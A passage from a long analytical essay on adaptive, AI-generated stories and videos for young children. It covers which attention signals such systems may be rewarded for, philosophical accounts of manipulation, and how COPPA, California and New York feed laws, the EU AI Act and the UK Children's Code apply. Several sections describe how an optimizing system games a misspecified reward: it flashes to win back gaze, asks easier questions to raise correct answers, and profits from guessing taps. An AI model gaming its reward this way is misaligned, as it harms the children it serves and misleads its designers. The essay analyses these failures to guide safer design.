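Shepherd suggests that children may fidget to keep themselves alert when a display is dull, and that stillness in front of a busy one may be a sign of overstimulation. The ratings fit both ideas, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the children were enjoying the scenery. She cites other research finding that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) learned better when they fidgeted more, and that children and teenagers sat stiller while gaming than while drawing.

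Most adults interpret stillness as learning. Shepherd showed American adults two five-second videos of the same child actor, who sat still in one and fidgeted with their hands in the other. The child's eyes stayed on the screen in both. Of the 193 adults who correctly identified the video with more movement, 171 thought the child was learning more in the still video, and 181 thought the child was more focused in it.

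The adults had to pick one of the videos and could not answer that there was no way to tell, so the result probably overstates their confidence. But if a system is trained on adults' judgements of whether children are engaged, the adults may label the still children as the ones who are learning, and the system will then reproduce their mistake. Robofriend's designers built in a similar assumption when they subtracted points for movement.

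### Rewarding a system for preventing them

A system rewarded for preventing looks away doesn't have to identify their causes, because the same flash on the screen may bring back children who are finished, lost, tired or overexcited. Designers also can no longer use looks away to find the scenes that children don't follow.

Looking away less does not always mean better attention, even without flashes. *Visual habituation in deaf and hearing infants* found that deaf infants looked away from a repeated picture less often than hearing infants did, but took longer to get used to it, meaning they learned the picture more slowly. Among the deaf infants, those who got used to it faster had better language scores. Hearing loss may change how infants use their eyes, so the comparison may not apply to other children.

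Rewarding looks away would be no better, since the system could earn the reward by being dull.

Rewarding stillness has similar problems. Judging by the fidgeting scores, it would probably favour busy pictures. It would also penalize children for dancing, pointing or acting out the story, which are some of the ways they show they have understood it.

The risk is greatest for babies. A five-year-old who has had enough can put down the tablet or complain, but a baby strapped into a seat can do little more than turn her head or cry. If she turns her head, a system rewarded for her gaze would adjust its output to make her look back.

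## Deciding what makes a signal a fair target

Many people would object to a system that keeps drawing a strapped-in baby's gaze back to the screen. Some would object to the method itself, but then they should also object to some ordinary teaching that uses it. Others would object because the baby gains nothing, so they should accept the method whenever a child does gain. A designer needs to know which objections are sound before deciding which attention signals a system may try to increase.

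### Influence that exploits weak self-control

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. Persuasion offers people reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to them. Coercion leaves people only one acceptable option, and they know it. Manipulation steers people without their realizing it, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they decide.

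Open temptation isn't manipulation by this definition. If friends openly tempt you with martinis when you shouldn't drink, you know what they are doing and can resist. Friends who secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol are manipulating you, even if you end up doing what you think best.

A child can hardly miss a flash on a tablet, so it looks more like the martini, but she doesn't know that the system flashed because she looked away, or that flashes have worked on her before. Susser and colleagues list three marks of a manipulative practice: it is hidden, it exploits a vulnerability and it targets particular people. They found all three in a reported plan, which Facebook denied carrying out, to aim advertisements on its platform at teenagers who felt insecure. Like the child, few of those teenagers would have known why an advertisement appeared at that moment.

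The definition also covers things that seem harmless. If the system simplifies the lost-dog story, the child doesn't know why that happened either. Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the only strictly necessary feature of manipulation, so the simpler story might count as manipulation, just as the articles about calories did. But they also require that somebody intended the influence to be hidden. A company that rewarded seconds of looking, and never learned that its system had started using flashes, might not count as manipulating the child.

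Klenk (2024) argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that influence is manipulative when it serves some goal and its method isn't chosen to show people reasons. Neither concealment nor intent is required. His example is YouTube's "watch next" algorithm, which recommends videos to serve its goal, whether or not people have any reason to watch them. By this definition, a system rewarded for getting a child to look manipulates the child even when it chooses a simpler story, because it would have chosen a flash if that had worked better. The manipulation comes from the reward, which designers can change.

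Babies are a problem for Klenk's definition, however. A father who sings his daughter to sleep isn't showing her reasons to sleep, and she couldn't understand them if he did. Klenk acknowledges that the definition needs more work to avoid covering too much.

An older idea about manipulation may suit young children better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Robert Noggle's view that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Noggle included attention, which falls short when people attend too much to something that matters less for their choice. He was writing about choices, but the idea extends naturally to a child following a story. A bark as the dog appears directs her attention to what matters in the story, unlike a bark over an empty garden. This difference exists even if she is too young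 to reflect on it.

### Teaching and play steer attention too

Adults steer children's attention all day, usually without explaining why. In *Benign Manipulation in Education*, Inon (2022) recalls thinking after one of his first days as a teacher that he had never lied so much in a day. He had told students he was sure they could do things when he wasn't sure at all, and invented competitions to make them concentrate.

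Some philosophers excuse such tactics because they are aimed at children. Inon cites Allen Wood, who accepts manipulation that trains a child in good habits. Inon also cites Marcia Baron, who wrote in 2003 that a tactic might not count as manipulation if its target was a child. The usual justification is that manipulation harms autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices, and that small children have little of it.

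Inon rejects this reasoning. He points out that adults often act without reflecting, and we still think they deserve respect as people who make their own choices. Children also learn to govern themselves partly because adults treat them as if they already could. He quotes the philosopher Amy Mullin, who argues that even young children have autonomy in areas where their wants are stable, they understand the options and they can control themselves.

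When to stop watching may be one of the first things a child can decide for herself. A four-year-old knows that there are toys on the floor and can often tell when she has had enough. A system that gets better at changing her mind each time she turns away interferes with one of the few decisions she can make. A six-month-old doesn't decide to stop in the same sense. The better objection in her case is that she can barely defend herself against the system and, as far as anyone can tell, gets very little from the programme.

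Inon asks what a well-meant manipulation leads to, whether it leaves both sides with an accurate understanding of the situation, and whether it breaks the child's trust, rather than setting a rule by age. One of his examples is a couple who took the long way home from the grandparents' house so that their toddler would fall asleep. At two and a half, the boy asked why getting there was so quick and getting back took so long. His parents could hear the question, explain themselves and stop if he minded, but a company that tunes a story from a distance would probably never hear such a question.

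Inon also warns that people who manipulate others to avoid resistance lose the information that the resistance would have given them. The designers of a system rewarded for keeping children from looking away would lose the same kind of information.

Somebody has to choose the cuts and sounds in every programme, but that doesn't by itself justify choosing the ones that hold attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival candidate out just as the doors close.

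### The child's interests

A designer could judge an influence only by what it does for the child, whatever its method. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child makes her best interests a primary consideration and calls for parental guidance suited to her developing capacities. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25* (2021) applies the Convention to digital technology. 5Rights Foundation's joint letter, *UNCRC General comment No. 25 Fifth Anniversary* (2026), stresses that children have the same rights online as offline.

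Judging by best interests explains why the simpler story seems acceptable and the flash doesn't. It also accounts for age, since a pause for an answer may help a four-year-old but mean nothing to a baby. And it permits some tuning that a strict rule against hidden influence might forbid. David Lowenstein, the former PBS Kids executive, told the Brookings panel in July 2026 that AI could make educational programmes more accessible to children with disabilities. For instance, a system might detect that a child with poor hearing keeps missing spoken clues, and add pictures.

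It is hard to decide what to compare the benefit with. Rachel Franz, who directs the young children's programme at Fairplay, told the panel that too much screen time can be harmful whatever the content, because it displaces play, company and the use of the senses. A ten-minute story that teaches a four-year-old two new words is a gain if she would otherwise have been bored in a waiting room, but probably a loss if she would have been talking to her grandmother. A system that measures only what children learn while watching would record the same success in both cases.

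Companies can also easily claim to serve children's interests. Jenny Radesky, the paediatrician on the panel, described AI-made videos whose makers add the alphabet and a few colours and then put "educational" in the title.

### What parents can see and agree to

Perhaps parents should decide which signals are fair targets, because they know their child and live with the results. Inon thinks parents are often well placed to judge when a manipulation would help, because they are close enough to notice how the child reacts.

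Parents' authority has limits, however. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, philosophers no longer defend the idea that it is limitless. Some want to restrict it severely. Hohl (2025), in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*, describes Matthew Clayton's argument that parents should remain neutral between comprehensive views, such as religions, out of respect for the independent adult their child will become. Clayton's concern is only distantly related to cartoons, and most parents would reject his conclusion. But parents can't authorize a company to shape a child in any way they may not shape the child themselves.

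Parents also have trouble seeing what they would be agreeing to. They can watch the programme, the child's face and the child's behaviour afterwards, but they can't see the reward or the versions the system tried and dropped. Previewing doesn't help much. A mother who watches an episode of *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood* on Monday knows what her son will see on Tuesday, but a closed-loop programme responds to whoever is watching, so what he sees may differ from what she previewed. She may also approve of the programme for a bad reason, since most of the adults in Shepherd's experiment thought a child was learning more when sitting still.

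Some parents have little real choice. Radesky said that families without childcare tell her YouTube keeps their children occupied while they work. In an analysis her group had not yet published, the videos children had watched scored lowest for quality in Black families, slightly higher in Hispanic families and highest in white families. She blames YouTube's recommendations more than the parents' choices, although the scores alone can't show which matters more. Franz argued that parents have no real choice about AI-made video either.

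A parent's agreement would mean more if they lost little by refusing. A service could offer the same stories without tuning, at the same price, so that a parent who said no would still get half an hour to work.

### The case for enjoyment

A child's love of a silly song needs no educational justification. Article 31 of the Convention protects rest, leisure and play, and the International Play Association's summary of the UN committee's guidance on that article describes play as valuable to children purely for the enjoyment it gives them.

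Teaching depends on enjoyment too. Lowenstein told the Brookings panel that a programme needs both learning and engagement, because even one grounded in the science of learning has no effect if nobody wants to watch it. Sweta Shah, the Brookings fellow who moderated the discussion, said that a video can give parents perhaps 20 minutes to make dinner, and that she is a better parent when she gets a break.

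These are good reasons to make programmes that children like, but they don't justify maximizing the time children spend watching. Lowenstein's point depends on children being engaged enough for the lesson to work, and the experiments with and without toys suggest that looking longer than that may add nothing. Shah's 20 minutes also end, and when dinner is ready, a parent wants the child to leave the screen without a fight, while a system rewarded for viewing time gains by keeping her there. Franz said that young children need natural stopping points to disengage, and that autoplay removes them.

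The right to leisure also covers time without entertainment. The same UN committee's *General comment No. 17* (2013) defines leisure as "time and space without obligations, entertainment or stimulus", which children may fill as they choose, so an absorbing video leaves them less of it.

Fun can also be mistaken for learning. Inon examined Kahoot!, a classroom quiz with points, time limits and catchy music. Most students enjoy it, and his own kept asking to play. But much of the research on Kahoot! relies on students' own reports of whether they are learning, and he found little evidence of actual learning beyond rote tasks such as vocabulary. He doesn't object to entertaining a class now and then, provided teachers don't confuse entertainment with learning. By the same standard, a company may fairly offer small children pure entertainment, but it should call it that and check that they are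 enjoying it, which long looks alone would not establish.

### The case against any commercial tuning

The strictest position is that no company should tune a product to young children's responses, whatever the target. Nobody on the Brookings panel went that far, but some of their arguments lead in that direction. Radesky called children's attention an important resource that companies can't simply mine for advertising money. Franz said YouTube's business model would be a problem even without AI-made video, because the company earns more the longer children stay. She noted that restrictions on personalized advertising have reduced what children's videos earn without removing this incentive. She wants laws that require companies to consider children's interests when they design a product, because in Fairplay's experience they rarely make meaningful changes voluntarily.

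The UN committee has recommended that states prohibit profiling children of any age for commercial purposes and keep companies from using emotional analytics to promote products and services to them, according to a summary on the legal website JD Supra. These recommendations seem to cover, at least in spirit, an advertising-funded app that reads a toddler's face to keep her watching. It is less clear whether they cover a subscription app that uses her answer to choose the next page.

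A ban on tuning would also be easier to enforce than a rule against bad targets. Small children can't understand the feedback loop, their parents can't see it, and the company chooses the target and holds the data. Under a ban, an inspector would only have to show that the programme changes in response to the child, without finding out what the system is rewarded for.

YouTube's public answers mostly concern video quality. Gioino reports Franz's estimate that about 5 per cent of YouTube videos for children under eight are high quality, and says the company replied by citing its high standards for YouTube Kids. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had already promised to build on the systems it uses against spam and clickbait. Better filtering would help, but a platform could remove every bad video and still rank the rest by how long they hold a child's attention.

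Lowenstein's reply is stronger. He argued that companies optimize for whatever earns them rewards, and that the problem is the incentive, not profit itself. His example was Alan Gershenfeld, who helped build the games company Activision. After becoming a father, Gershenfeld turned to games meant to make money and help young people grow.

Lowenstein also described how PBS Kids tests unfinished programmes on children and changes them if the children become confused, lose interest or don't learn what the producers intended. This is also a way of tuning programmes to children's responses. PBS is a public broadcaster, but a flat commercial ban would stop a private studio from doing the same, which would probably make its programmes worse.

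A more plausible ban would let people test and revise programmes but forbid companies from using software to adapt them to an individual child. Even under that ban, a confused five-year-old would lose the simpler story. A baby would lose almost nothing, since there is little sign that she follows any version. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for the youngest children and weakens as they become able to show what they have understood.

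### Five tests for a target

Each of these arguments suggests something a designer can check, even though their supporters disagree. A system should be rewarded for raising a signal only if the signal passes all five tests below.

| Test | What the designer should show | Who would reject the test |
|---|---|---|
| Does raising it benefit the child? | She understands, can do or enjoys more than she otherwise would | Those who leave the choice to parents, since designers shouldn't decide what is good for other people's children |
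| Does it still track that benefit once optimized? | The benefit also appears in programmes that a system has already tuned to the target | Defenders of engagement who see watching as the benefit itself, so that nothing can come apart |
| Can the child easily stop? | The programme has natural endings, and the system earns nothing by bringing her back | Those who judge only by best interests, since adults rightly make children finish some things |
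| Could a well-informed caregiver endorse the method? | A plain description of the reward and of what the system changes would satisfy a careful parent | Supporters of a ban, who think that parents' approval gives companies cover |
| Who gains if it is wrong? | Mistakes cost the company money, or at least don't earn it any | Those who judge by outcomes alone, since the child is no better off if nobody profits |

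Even a well-intentioned target should also be tested for whether it still measures what it is meant to once a system optimizes for it. Lowenstein wants companies to measure children's development as seriously as they measure clicks. But if a company rewards its system for correct answers, the system may learn to ask easier questions, and the child would learn less. Someone who condemns only deliberate manipulation might excuse that because nobody planned it.

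The objection to letting children stop is reasonable when an adult is present. A father who insists that his daughter finish brushing her teeth knows why it matters, can see whether she is upset and will let her go after two minutes. Software that keeps her watching has none of these safeguards unless somebody builds them in.

Knowing who gains from a mistake helps predict whether it will last. If a company funded by advertising wrongly believes that longer viewing means more learning, it has little reason to question the belief, because longer viewing also brings in more revenue. Fairplay told Gioino that the top channels showing AI slop to children earn more than $4.25 million a year. By contrast, if a subscription service rewards correct answers but its questions are too easy, bored children stop using it, parents cancel, and the company has a reason to look for the fault. Subscriptions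 don't guarantee this, because a parent may also keep paying for an app that keeps a child quiet.

To apply the caregiver test, the company could describe what its system does in words a parent would understand. One description might be, "When your daughter looks away, the app tries different sounds until she looks back." Another might be, "When your daughter looks away, the app asks her where the dog is, and tells the story more simply if she doesn't know." Many parents would probably refuse the first and accept the second, but the company would have to ask them to find out.

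## Checking what the law lets a system collect and optimize

An app can fail all five of those tests and still be legal. Most laws that protect children online cover privacy or social media feeds, and few cover what a company may optimize its software for. There are three separate legal questions: whether the company may collect a signal, whether it may use the signal to personalize a programme, and whether it may use the signal to keep a child watching.

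A hypothetical tablet app generates stories for four-year-olds. While a child watches, the front camera films her face. Software on the tablet estimates where she is looking and deletes each frame immediately. If she keeps looking, the app adds scenes to the story. On-device camera processing already exists. The company behind Lingokids, a learning app for young children, tells parents that the app's camera activities process everything on the device and transmit nothing. It also says the app never uses the camera to monitor children.

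### The American privacy rule

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, applies the law through a rule it amended in 2025. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A commercial service aimed at children must notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information.

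The eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions* classifies any video containing a child's image as personal information. Since the amendment, it has also included biometric identifiers that can be used to recognize a person, such as faceprints, voiceprints and gait patterns. The story app would therefore need a parent's consent to send its camera footage to a server. The FTC considered but rejected an exception for biometric data that a company deletes promptly.

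A gaze estimate such as "20 degrees to the left" doesn't identify anybody. The FTC had proposed to cover all data derived from a child's face, voice or gait, but it dropped that wording as too broad. One commenter asked it to add brain-wave and heart-rate patterns, and the final list of examples includes neither. Children's advocates warned that companies could use biometric data to maximize engagement. The FTC called such concerns compelling, but the definition it adopted depends on whether the data can identify a child, so it gives much less protection to data that only tracks her attention.

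Processing on the tablet matters even more. In its published answers to companies' questions, the FTC says that an app that lets children decorate photos isn't "collecting" personal information if the photos never leave the device. By the same reasoning, the story app collects nothing when it estimates gaze on the tablet, and COPPA doesn't require it to ask a parent.

But that depends on where the generator runs. If it runs in a data centre, the tablet has to request the extra scenes, and the company can infer from each request that the child was still looking. Combined with the tablet's identification number, this is arguably information about the child, which the rule treats as personal. The company could avoid the problem by generating the scenes on the tablet or having the tablet download a long and a short version beforehand.

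A company might also rely on an exception for "support for internal operations". This lets it collect a persistent identifier, such as a device number, without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information and needs the identifier for listed purposes, which include personalizing content. The company may not use the information to contact a particular child or "amass a profile" on her, except as the listed purposes allow. A six-month record of the scenes that kept one child watching looks very much like a profile, but the company could argue that personalization requires it. I would not want to build a product that depends on that argument, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it.

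In 2024 the FTC proposed a limit on the third use, keeping children watching. The proposal would have barred companies relying on this exception from using identifiers to contact a child in ways that "encourage or prompt use" of a service. Most commenters opposed it, some because it would also stop homework reminders. The FTC agreed that it was too broad and dropped it. The agency also declined a request from state attorneys general to stop the exception from covering personalization based on what users search for, buy and watch. The original proposal would probably not have covered the story app, which contacts nobody and may collect no identifier.

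The FTC said it might instead use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices, against companies that encourage prolonged use and so increase the risk of harm to children. To prove that longer stories are unfair, it would have to show substantial injury, and the evidence of lasting harm from children's video is weak. Deception would be easier to prove, for example if the company told parents that the camera was only for games.

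The rule still limits what companies can do after a parent consents. They may not keep children's data indefinitely and must have a retention policy that gives specific purposes, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Finalizes Its First Updates to Children's Privacy Rule Since 2013*. They also need separate consent before they disclose the data to others, as Alston & Bird's *FTC Publishes Amendments to COPPA Rule* explains. But the rule does not stop a company with the right consents from using a child's gaze to lengthen a story.

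Asking the child a question can involve more legal work than watching her eyes, because a recording of her voice is personal information. The FTC lets companies collect a recording without consent only as a replacement for written words, and they must delete it promptly and use it for nothing else. A spoken answer such as "behind the shed" might qualify, but the company could not keep the recording to improve its speech recognition. If the child taps a picture instead, the company collects no voice recording.

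### State laws on addictive feeds

California's SB 976 bars a service from giving a user it knows to be a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines such a feed as one that selects or ranks several pieces of media "generated or shared by users" based on information about the user or the device (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). Parents must also be able to limit their child's time on such a feed, with a default limit of one hour a day.

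The story app seems to fall outside this definition because it makes its own stories. The law also excludes media that a user has expressly requested, which could exempt a story about a lost dog even if a lawyer argued that the child who asked for it had "generated" it. YouTube's main feed fits the definition much better. The law therefore applies more clearly to a recommender that ranks bulk-produced AI videos than to a generator that remakes a story for one child.

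The law has survived its main court challenges so far. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a request from NetChoice, a technology trade group, to block the feed provisions. Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately, arguing that choosing what to show people is a form of free speech. On 5 August 2026 Judge Davila denied their request for an injunction. He reasoned that the feeds express no message of the companies' own and are "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests, even though employees had chosen to maximize engagement.

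Later that month he also refused to block the provisions during the companies' appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit could still block them, and in September the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other organizations asked it to rule for the companies. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) explains their argument that the law also violates teenagers' right to receive speech.

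A state would find it harder to defend extending such a law to generated stories. Davila was considering feeds of other people's videos, whereas a company that generates a story can claim it as its own speech. The state could answer that it was regulating only how the system responds to the child's gaze, and that this response is as automatic as a feed. No court has ruled on that distinction.

New York has a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act. The state released final rules in July 2026, and the law takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The law will require a parent's consent for addictive feeds and night-time notifications. It covers services that display user-generated content and get at least 20 per cent of their user traffic interactions from personalized feeds, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes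 First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026). This law would not cover the story app either.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act reaches further because it covers online services that children are likely to use. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of an injunction against the Act but left some restrictions blocked (Reuters, *US appeals court voids most of injunction*, 2026). A company in California would need to check which of the Act's duties currently apply.

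### European platforms and privacy

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans advertising to minors based on profiling. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the article exempt micro and small enterprises unless the Commission has designated their platforms as very large, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them as its benchmark for compliance, as the National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025) notes.

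These guidelines come closer than any American rule to regulating the choice of a reward. Under them, platforms should prioritize what children explicitly ask for. Platforms may rely on implicit signals of engagement only when that is in the child's best interests, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025). A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines* gives watch time and click-through rates as examples of implicit signals, and gaze would presumably count as well.

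But Article 28 applies only to online platforms, which this law defines as services that store information for their users and share it with the public, as YouTube does. It doesn't apply to an app that only plays its own stories to one child.

European privacy law applies separately, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) noted in its comments on the guidelines. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the use of personal data as well as its collection, so on-device processing is a weaker defence than in the United States. The company is normally responsible because it decided why and how the app uses the camera, though it could reply that it never has access to the data. If the company relies on consent, a parent has to give it for a four-year-old.

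### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It can apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion.

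A four-year-old's weak control over her attention is plausibly such a vulnerability, and a story that gets longer whenever she looks at it could distort her behaviour by keeping her from stopping. Significant harm is harder to establish, since ten extra minutes would hardly qualify, though months of lost sleep might. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a game that analyses each child's behaviour and uses unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The story app is milder, but it would be closer to this example if it learned to add a cliffhanger whenever a child began to look away.

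Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so the ban doesn't cover every use of a camera. The Commission's guidelines allow software that tracks where students look during an online exam, but they don't allow schools to use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. If a nursery used the story app, the law might let the app record gaze direction but not use the same camera to produce an "interest score". The ban doesn't apply at home, although the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk.

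### The British Children's Code

The United Kingdom's Children's Code explains how data protection law applies to online services that children are likely to use. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, must take the code into account when it enforces the law, and so must the courts. A service that ignores the code will find it harder to show that it complies with the law, but it isn't automatically breaking the law. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, a guide for businesses, says that some of the code's principles are now part of the UK's version of the GDPR.

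Under the code's fifth standard, services should not use children's data in ways that are detrimental to their wellbeing. The ICO's *Detrimental use of data* discusses reward loops, continuous scrolling and autoplay, and cites advice from the UK's Chief Medical Officers that companies should take a precautionary approach while the evidence is incomplete. The ICO also advises services to avoid using personal data to extend use automatically when they could let the child make an active choice, and the story app does almost exactly what this advice warns against. In a separate summary of the standard, the ICO lists "loss of time" as a harm in its own right, so a regulator might not need evidence of damage to a child's attention.

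Under two other standards, services should keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason, taking account of the child's best interests, and should avoid nudging children into giving up data or privacy. The ICO's consultation draft, *Age appropriate design code*, would also have barred nudges that "extend their use", but the final nudging standard omits those words. Like the FTC, the ICO drafted an explicit rule against prolonging use and then dropped it, though the fifth standard restricts much of the same conduct.

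The company could fix the app for the British market fairly easily by ending the story at its planned length and then asking the child whether she wants another.

### The United Nations' guidance

General comment No. 25 recommends against using emotional analytics to promote products to children. According to JD Supra, this recommendation also covers neuromarketing, which usually means using measurements of the brain or body to make marketing more effective. A toy that chose pictures by a baby's brain waves, as the researchers did in the infant experiment, would raise this concern if it did so to sell something. The concern applies less obviously to a gaze estimate used only to lengthen a story.

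The comment interprets the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which binds the countries that have ratified it. The United States has not ratified it. Courts and regulators elsewhere may use the comment to decide what a child's best interests require, but no one can fine a company under it.

### What the rules mean for the story app

| What the app does | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
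|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates gaze and sends nothing | No parental consent needed under COPPA | GDPR may apply | UK GDPR and the code may apply |
| Uploads video of the child's face | Barred without parental consent | Needs a legal basis, such as parental consent | Needs a legal basis, such as parental consent |
| Simplifies the story when she looks away | No specific bar | Allowed if it meets privacy law | Allowed, but profiling should normally be off by default |
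| Adds scenes while she keeps looking | No specific bar, though Section 5 could apply | Barred if significant harm is reasonably likely | Contrary to the code's guidance if it uses personal data |
| Scores children's interest in a nursery | Consent needed if it collects personal data | Barred on the Commission's reading if it uses emotion recognition | Privacy law applies |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same entry in the American column, even though one version helps a child follow the story and the other keeps her watching. COPPA's requirements depend on what data a company collects and where it goes, and both versions use the same data on the tablet. A company could switch the app's reward from correct answers to seconds of looking without asking parents again, provided no new data left the tablet.

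Parents might not find out either. The Digital Services Act makes platforms explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, but the story app isn't a platform. COPPA's notices describe what a company collects and how it uses that information, so a company that collects no information has nothing to disclose.

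## Sorting signals into targets, inputs, limits and exclusions

The law mostly leaves the choice of reward to the company, so its designers have to decide how the system may use each signal. Some signals should be exclusions, which the system neither records nor responds to, because they reveal too little about a child or are too easy to misuse.

The roles below apply to a system running in a child's home. Researchers could still measure heart rate, for example, in a study that a parent has agreed to.

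| Signal | What it can show | How a generator could inflate or suppress it | Age limits | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking | Something is holding her gaze | Flashes, cuts, cliffhangers | Weak clue to understanding from 3; before that, only in group comparisons from 18 months | Input |
| Session length | How long she stayed | Autoplay, stories without endings | All ages | Limit |
| Return visits | Liking, habit or a parent's need for a break | Cliffhangers, daily prizes | All ages | Exclusion |
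| Replays | Liking, or a wish to understand | Missing endings, a glowing replay button | Once she can ask | Input |
| Turning to a sudden sound | She heard it | More and louder sounds | All ages | Exclusion |
| Facial expression | Perhaps amusement | Silly or startling noises | All ages | Exclusion |
| Pupil size | Light, arousal or effort | Darker pictures | All ages | Exclusion |
| Heart rate and EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) | Absorption or a response to something new | Anything striking | All ages | Exclusion |
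| Stillness | Very little by itself | Busy pictures | All ages | Exclusion |
| Taps | Understanding, if they answer a question | Glowing buttons, unlimited guesses | From about 2 or 3 | Target for first answers only |
| Spoken answers | Understanding | Hints, easier questions | From about 3 | Target |
| Pointing and imitation | Understanding without words | Showing her the answer first | From about 18 months | Target, scored by an adult |
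| The child's questions | Curiosity or confusion | A muddled story | Once she can ask | Input |
| Looks away | She may be finished, lost, tired, overexcited or distracted | Flashes suppress them, dullness adds them | All ages | Input |
| Requests to stop | She has had enough | A hidden stop button | All ages, including a baby who fusses or turns away for good | Limit |

Every target in the table requires a child to show what she has understood, and none applies before 18 months. Session length and requests to stop are limits because a system that could weigh them against correct answers would sometimes keep a tired child for one more question.

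Bodily signals are hard to interpret even before anyone optimizes them. Toddlers' hearts slowed about as much during a distorted version of *Teletubbies* as during the normal one. Pupils widen in dim light, and their response to a video also depends on the viewer. When Shepherd showed young adults "brain rot" videos and matched control videos, the difference in pupil size varied with how much the viewer liked brain rot.

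### Replays, laughter and taps

The *Blue's Clues* experiment showed that a replay can be very good for a child. A system should therefore play the lost-dog story again when a child asks, as long as she has time left.

But the generator shouldn't be rewarded for the replay. It could get more replays by never fully showing where the dog was hiding. Parents and autoplay also start many replays, so a replay count wouldn't reflect only the child's choices.

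The children in the experiment improved with an episode that stayed the same. A generator could also change the story each time, which might hold a five-year-old's attention for longer, but unless testing shows that variations help, the system should replay the version she asked for. It can still use her request as an input, for instance by asking a slightly harder question afterwards.

Laughter is a harder case, because enjoyment is itself a benefit. A child who laughs when the dog comes home wearing the neighbour's hat has probably followed the story, but a child can laugh at a rude noise without following it. Rude noises are fine in a programme sold as pure entertainment, but a system rewarded for every laugh would repeat one until it stopped working and then switch to another. Laughter also doesn't always mean enjoyment, since children sometimes laugh when they are being tickled and want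 it to stop.

Producers could reasonably count laughs in test sessions, with an adult in the room who can see what was funny and whether the children were happy. I would keep laughter out of the live reward.

A child may tap a picture to answer a question or because it is shiny. Suppose an app shows three pictures, asks where the dog is and lets the child keep tapping until she gets it right. A child who knows the answer needs one tap, while a child who guesses without repeating a picture needs two on average. A system rewarded for each tap would therefore get twice as much reward from the guessing child, and a system rewarded when the child eventually finds the dog would get the same from both. Only the first tap after a question is good evidence of understanding, and only if the correct picture doesn't glow, wiggle or always appear under her thumb.

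### How accurately devices read young children

Even a well-chosen signal is of little use if the device measures it inaccurately. *Comparing automated gaze classifiers in infant looking studies* (Hagihara, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) tested three programs on webcam videos of 47 infants at home, aged about 2 to 13 months. The best program, iCatcher+, matched human coders' judgements of whether the infant was looking at the screen in 85.4 per cent of video frames. The other two matched them in 74.0 and 69.7 per cent, though the lowest-scoring program ran without the calibration it is designed for. On a small sample of the videos, two trained people agreed 95.9 per cent of the time.

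These figures are probably better than a product would achieve. Hagihara and colleagues left out frames that the human coders found unclear, as well as 13 infants whose sessions had technical errors. All three programs did worse when infants moved their faces more, as a baby at home will.

Overall agreement also does not show the error that matters most for a system that responds when a child looks away. *iCatcher+* (Erel, Shannon and colleagues, 2023) reports its program's errors for infants filmed at home. The program missed 23 per cent of the frames in which a human coder said the infant was looking away, and wrongly reported a look away in 5.5 per cent of the frames in which the infant was looking at the screen. It gave no reading for about a fifth of the frames.

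Because infants spend most of their time looking at the screen, even an error rate of 5.5 per cent would produce many false reports of looking away. If they look for 20 seconds and then away for 1.6, as infants in one eye-tracking study roughly did, they are looking away in about 74 of every 1,000 frames. The program would detect 57 of those and wrongly flag 51 of the other 926, so almost half of its reports would be false. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row would remove some of the errors, but a system that reacted at once would often respond when the infant had not looked away.

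Laboratory eye trackers are much more precise. According to *Attention to text in video predicts young children's orthographic knowledge*, the Tobii Pro Fusion is typically accurate to about 0.3 degrees, which is roughly 3 millimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. But *Sex differences in face looking preferences at birth* explains that neither laboratory nor webcam trackers suit newborns, who can't follow the calibration and often keep their eyes half closed.

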